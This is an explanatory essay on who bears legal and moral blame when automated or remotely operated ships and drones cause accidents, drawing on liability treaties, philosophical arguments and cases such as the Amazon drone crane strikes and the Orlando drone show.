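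In the first variant, the log records the operator overruling the software just before a death, which looks bad for the operator even though rejecting the advice was right. If the software had instead advised a turn at 40 seconds and the operator had refused it at once, the refusal would have decided the outcome. Investigators therefore need to simulate what would have happened after each choice.

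In the third case, the answer depends on whether the workload was reasonable, and the law gives little guidance. For aircraft, New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones* reports that no specific UK law forbids one pilot from controlling several, which leaves the position uncertain. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, considered a fixed maximum and decided against it. A fixed number would be easy to enforce but would treat calm and stormy days alike. Without one, a court has to work out afterwards how much the operator could have handled.

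### Three diagnoses

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the most troubling possibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
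3. Nobody can therefore fairly take the blame for some of what it does.

The second premise is weaker when the developer freezes a ship's software before approval, so that it stops learning and behaves in service as it did in tests. The owner still cannot know which boat the software will misjudge, but tests can show roughly how often it will make such errors, and the owner can fairly take blame for accepting too high a rate. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the gap does not exist, because holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

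A small gap in responsibility probably remains. If the developer tested well, the owner chose carefully and the operator had no time to react, nobody may deserve blame for a death. That also happens with ordinary machines, and it need not stop the victim's family from receiving compensation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can get too much of the blame for an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator can absorb blame in a similar way and protect the technology. Designers, managers and software share control of the system, but the operator is the most visible part of it. People look for a human decision close to the moment of failure and usually find one. Because the operator was officially in charge and could override the system, they get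 the blame even if they had little real control. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

This is a claim about how people behave, so the findings of real inquiries can count against it. After the Nogales crash, for instance, the NTSB criticised the manufacturer and the agency as well as the pilot. The nearest human may also deserve the blame. An operator who ignored ten clear alerts, with plenty of time to act on each, would not be a scapegoat just because the software made the first mistake.

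Leite Neves da Luz describes a capability gap that exists before any accident, when a master is named responsible but lacks the means to command. The master depends on the people who choose the sensors, design the displays, buy the data link and set the staffing. If they fall short, even a competent master cannot do the job. Leite Neves da Luz thinks this describes the risk more precisely than a responsibility gap does. There must also be enough evidence after an accident for somebody to establish whether intervention was realistically possible.

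One objection is that no captain has full capability at all times. A captain asleep in a cabin cannot see a fishing boat, yet remains in command. The argument therefore needs a threshold, and it gives no figure for "ample time". It also does not settle who is to blame for the gap. The company may have bought a poor console, the flag state may have approved it, and the master may have known about it for a year without complaining. The advantage of the argument is that an inspector can look for the gap with a stopwatch before there is a fatal accident.

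### Telling them apart

Investigators would need different evidence for each of the three diagnoses. To identify a responsibility gap, they would have to find that competent people had tested the software on boats hauling nets, that it had passed, and that nobody could have foreseen this failure. One earlier near miss with a net would greatly weaken that case. To identify a moral crumple zone, they would compare each person's share of the blame with their share of control, looking at who lost a job, who faced charges and whose equipment stayed in service unchanged. To identify a capability gap, they would measure how long the task takes, as the Trondheim researchers did with their ferries, and compare that with the time the operator had.

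In the invented collision, the operator had ten useful seconds but needed twenty, which is a capability gap. The collision is also an example of a crumple zone if the company dismisses the operator without changing the alert timing. That is most likely in the variant where the operator rejected the advice, because the log then looks like a record of human error.

An operating team's lack of authority is harder to measure than its lack of time. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized in busy waters on its way back to port. The marine team had been worried about the weather, but commercial pressure prolonged the mission and the vessel went beyond its planned limits. The team evidently lacked the authority to end the mission, and better software would not have given it to them. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme, called for clear lines of responsibility.

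### Who pays after a collision at sea

Under the 1910 Collision Convention, which English law follows, shipowners share the cost of a collision according to fault. Suppose a cargo ship collides with a fishing boat, killing a fisherman, and a court puts 80% of the fault on the ship and 20% on the boat for keeping a poor lookout. The ship's owner pays 80% of the damage to the boat, but the fisherman's family can claim the full amount for his death from the ship's owner, who can then seek a share from the boat's owner.

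If nobody was at fault, or the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own losses. The logs are therefore valuable evidence in court. An owner whose records have disappeared might benefit from the doubt, unless the judge holds the missing records against them.

The convention refers to the fault of a ship, and its drafters had no reason to think about people operating ships from shore. But it makes the ship liable for the mistakes of a harbour pilot, who usually does not work for the owner. A court could reasonably also hold the ship liable for the mistakes of a remote operator employed by a separate company.

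Another treaty, the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, caps what the owner pays. For a ship of 3,000 gross tonnage, the current limits are about 4.2 million special drawing rights for death and injury and 2.1 million for other claims. (A special drawing right is an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly 1.4 US dollars.) The ship's manager and operator can use the same cap, and so can people whose mistakes the owner is responsible for. The treaty does not list software developers among those who can use the cap, so claimants who can prove a defect or negligence have a reason to sue the developer as well.

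The owner loses the cap on liability only by causing the loss intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. One bad prediction by the software would fall far short of this test. The owner would be more likely to lose the cap if its directors knew that the software had repeatedly steered at boats with nets out and kept using it.

A chemical spill would come under stricter rules once the HNS Convention on hazardous and noxious substances enters into force. The convention makes the shipowner pay without proof of fault and carry insurance. It also bars most claims against the crew and others who perform services for the ship, which would probably protect a remote operator. BIMCO (2026), a shipowners' association, reports an estimate that 65,000 ships will need insurance certificates under the convention.

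IMO has not settled how the older treaties apply to automated ships. Its review left liability for decisions made by software among the key unresolved issues, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. INTERCARGO (2026), which represents owners of bulk carriers, reported that measures for these ships were still on the agenda of IMO's Legal Committee in April.

### Who pays when a drone falls

Under section 76 of Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner of an aircraft in flight must pay for damage it causes to people or property on land or water, even if the victim can't prove fault. If a delivery drone falls through a greenhouse, its owner pays, whether the pilot accepted bad advice, the link failed or another drone was in trouble. Owners can usually insure against such damage more easily than victims can investigate a drone's software. After paying, the owner can try to recover the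 money from whoever was at fault.

Part of an airline's liability to passengers also does not depend on fault. During its consultation, the Law Commission provisionally considered the rules for passengers and cargo adequate for aircraft without a pilot on board, according to the law firm Weightmans.

The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) acknowledges that more may need to be done on product liability for aircraft that rely on AI. Britain's Consumer Protection Act dates from 1987, when few products depended on software, and it is doubtful whether a program supplied over the internet counts as a product under it.

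The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help the fisherman's family if EU law applied to their claim, but the shipowner could not use them to recover the cost of the dented hull, because only individuals can claim under the directive. The shipowner would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit the developer's liability to a small sum.

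### What insurers need to know

Insurers have raised more questions about liability than they have answered. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that advises insurers, points to two issues in the Law Commission's review: what happens to a pilot's legal duty when software does the work, and how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between people and systems. *Report from IMO’s Legal Committee (LEG 112)*, from the international union of marine insurers (IUMI), notes the committee's revised timetable for automated ships but takes no position on who should pay for a remote operator's mistake.

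Liability insurers generally expect shipowners to keep their ships' certificates valid, so an owner who moves control to an unapproved backup centre in an emergency might put the cover at risk. Owners should consider getting the insurer's written consent beforehand, because without it a manager may hesitate to transfer control when the ships need it.

Automated ships that share software and an operations centre might all fail in the same way at once, which rarely happens with conventional ships that have separate crews. An insurer that prices the automated ships as separate risks will charge too little. It therefore needs to know how many insured ships one faulty update could affect, including ships that belong to different owners.

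### An operator in another country

After the container ship Solong hit a tanker off the Humber in March 2025, police arrested the Solong's captain on suspicion of gross negligence manslaughter. Marine Industry News' *North Sea collision* reports that the captain was Russian, the ship was registered in Portugal, and one of its crew is believed to have died. A coastal state's police can thus arrest a captain even when the ship is foreign.

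The operator in the invented collision is in Norway, where English police have no powers. England could still claim jurisdiction because the death happened in its waters, but it would need Norway's help to question or extradite the operator. Norway could also investigate because the operator acted there, and Panama because the ship flies its flag, each under its own laws.

After a collision on the high seas, article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the accused person's own country to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". It is unclear whether this protects an operator who works for a separate company and has never been on board, so another state that wants to prosecute could argue that it does not.

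Gross negligence is hard to prove in English law, and an operator who had only ten useful seconds to act would have a strong defence. The company is more exposed to prosecution. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can convict a company if the way its senior managers organised its work played a substantial part in a gross failure that caused a death. The Act covers deaths in British territorial waters, even if the company is foreign. A staffing plan that left one person to handle two emergencies would be important evidence.

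For aircraft, Weightmans reports that the Law Commission provisionally proposed keeping operators criminally liable under the Air Navigation Order. The commission's final recommendations of May 2026, listed on its *Aviation autonomy* page, include reallocating the pilot's responsibilities when a flight is fully autonomous. Otherwise an offence that only a pilot can commit would apply to nobody. The commission also wants hijacking law to cover people who seize an aircraft electronically without boarding it. The government has yet to decide whether to accept these recommendations.

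Remote operators may also lack protections that crews have. IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025) reports the adoption of guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained over alleged crimes. The Maritime Labour Convention defines a seafarer as someone who works on board, so a remote operator arrested at an airport while on holiday might not be covered by the guidelines. An employer should agree in advance to pay for a lawyer independent of the company, because the company's best defence may be to blame the operator.

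### The records an inquiry needs

Under IMO's Code, a ship's systems should log enough detail to restore a complete record of its operation, including remote operations and automated decisions (II/9.10). The company should keep the data for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and accident investigators on request. Data stored on board should survive an accident. Software should also be open to audit and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it (II/10.5).

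For the invented collision, investigators would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and the software's predictions | Whether the software detected the nets, and where it expected the boat to go |
| The exact software version and settings | Whether the developer can reproduce the advice |
| A recording of all the operator's screens | What the operator could see, and which other ships needed attention |
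| The times at which messages left and arrived | Whether the alert or the order came late |
| Conversations at the centre | Who thought they were in control |
| The staffing plan and the duty list | Whether the company had followed its own approval |
| Earlier near misses and complaints | Whether managers knew about the problem |

Timestamps need particular care. If the clocks on the ship and at the centre differ by 3 seconds, an acceptance logged 8 seconds before impact could have come 5 or 11 seconds before it. Conversations are also easy to overlook. A ship's voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, records voices on the bridge, but when the ship is uncrewed the important conversations happen ashore.

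Keeping data for thirty days is enough after an obvious collision, provided that somebody stops the system from deleting it, but too short to detect a pattern of near misses over a season. Limited storage is a weak reason for not keeping data longer, since a month of video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 1.6 terabytes per camera. A company could at least keep records of every override, late response and unexplained manoeuvre for several years.

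The Code's record-keeping provisions also do not cover many of the vessels now in service. IMO only invites governments to apply the Code to ships below 500 gross tonnage. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* calls the Code a useful model but says it does not directly apply to the operations the guidance covers.

### Two drones and a crane in Arizona

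On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's factual report, reproduced by the independent research site NTSB Reports (2025), gives a precise timeline.

Amazon's ground crews normally looked for new obstacles from a rooftop twice a day. They checked at 06:58 and found nothing in the way. The mobile crane was already at the building site but was not raised until between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next check was not due until about midday. The crane's operator said the boom was about 197 feet (60 metres) high, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet.

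The first drone's data stopped at 09:49:03, close to the crane. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and began to inspect the damage. The second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes later, according to its NTSB Reports entry. It reached the crane in under two minutes.

The ground crews could not have seen the crane because it was not yet up when they looked, and nobody had told them to look again before midday. The remote pilots' role is less clear. The NTSB's account does not cover what was on their screens, whether losing contact with the first drone raised an alert, or whether anyone could have held the second drone on the ground. Seven minutes is a long time compared with a typical takeover. A rule stopping all departures from the site after one unexplained loss would have prevented the second collision, even if nobody yet understood the first.

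The NTSB gave no probable cause in the report and made no recommendations. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane went up after the morning check. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, Amazon found no fault with the drones, added visual inspections and resumed flights two days after the accident. More inspections make sense, but they fix only the first failure.

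This looks like a capability gap, because the company relied on people to find obstacles but had them look only twice a day. Matthias's argument hardly applies, since anyone can predict that a drone will hit a crane it has not detected. There is also no sign of a crumple zone, because no individual pilot or ground worker publicly took the blame.

### A drone show in Orlando

In the second case, the pilot was at the site but was supervising far more aircraft than one person could control individually. On 21 December 2024, a holiday show flew 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* names the company as Sky Elements. The board published its final report on 15 September 2026.

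Five minutes before the Lake Eola drone show, five drones failed to accept their launch data, according to WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap*. A restart fixed most of them, and the team removed two. At the countdown, the system showed the pilot "green", but the drones did not rise evenly.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the findings. The flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of position, which brought the drones closer to the crowd, and the pilot had not updated the virtual boundary meant to contain them. The pilot then lost control of 43 drones but let the show continue. He or she later said that stepping in could have created more hazards. The drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute.

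The findings mostly concern what the pilot did, and Sky Elements agreed that its procedures "were not followed that night". That wording directs attention to the people at the lake. But the company now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings, larger safety zones and settings that nobody can change by accident or in haste. Each of these would have made the pilot's mistakes less likely or less dangerous, and the company could have introduced them before the accident.

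The pilot made serious mistakes and had time to avoid them before take-off, so this is not a pure crumple zone. The pilot told investigators that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference. This suggests pressure to start on time, which a second pilot with the power to delay the show could have resisted. Once the drones were falling, the pilot faced a capability gap, with very little time and no obviously safe option.

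The boy's mother sued the company and the city as well as the person at the controls. The parties have reached a confidential settlement that still needs a judge's approval. A settlement can pay for the boy's care without publicly establishing how much of the fault was the company's. The NTSB's report explains more about the accident, but US law bars the board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages so that its investigators can concentrate on prevention.

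### Accidents without a full inquiry

At sea, the most relevant recent case is the collision on 19 September 2025 between the crew boat Iceni Legend and the uncrewed vessel X-18 in a wind farm off Lowestoft, England. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch is investigating, according to Riviera's *UK government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision*. The branch has not yet published findings on what the remote operators could see.

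CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, an anonymous account of a similar collision, shows why it also matters what the other vessel's crew could see. The crew boat was heading into the sun's glare, and those aboard did not see the low uncrewed craft, which sank at once. An operator ashore might have seen the crew boat clearly and wrongly assumed that its crew could see the uncrewed craft. Investigators would need to know what was on the operator's screens to establish whether this happened.

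Smaller accidents may get no independent investigation. The NTSB decided not to investigate when an Amazon drone struck a cable in Texas in November 2025, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A year later, an Amazon drone hit a wire in Michigan just after making a delivery. A resident told a local television station that he had realised the drone was under the wire and would rise into it, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Both the FAA and the NTSB are investigating the Michigan accident, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

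Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, and no public agency could investigate every cable strike in depth. In most of these accidents, the only investigator is the company that may have to pay. Regulators could require that company to publish a short account of each accident, including what the pilot saw and could have done, so that other companies learn of the hazard before their own drones fly up into a cable.
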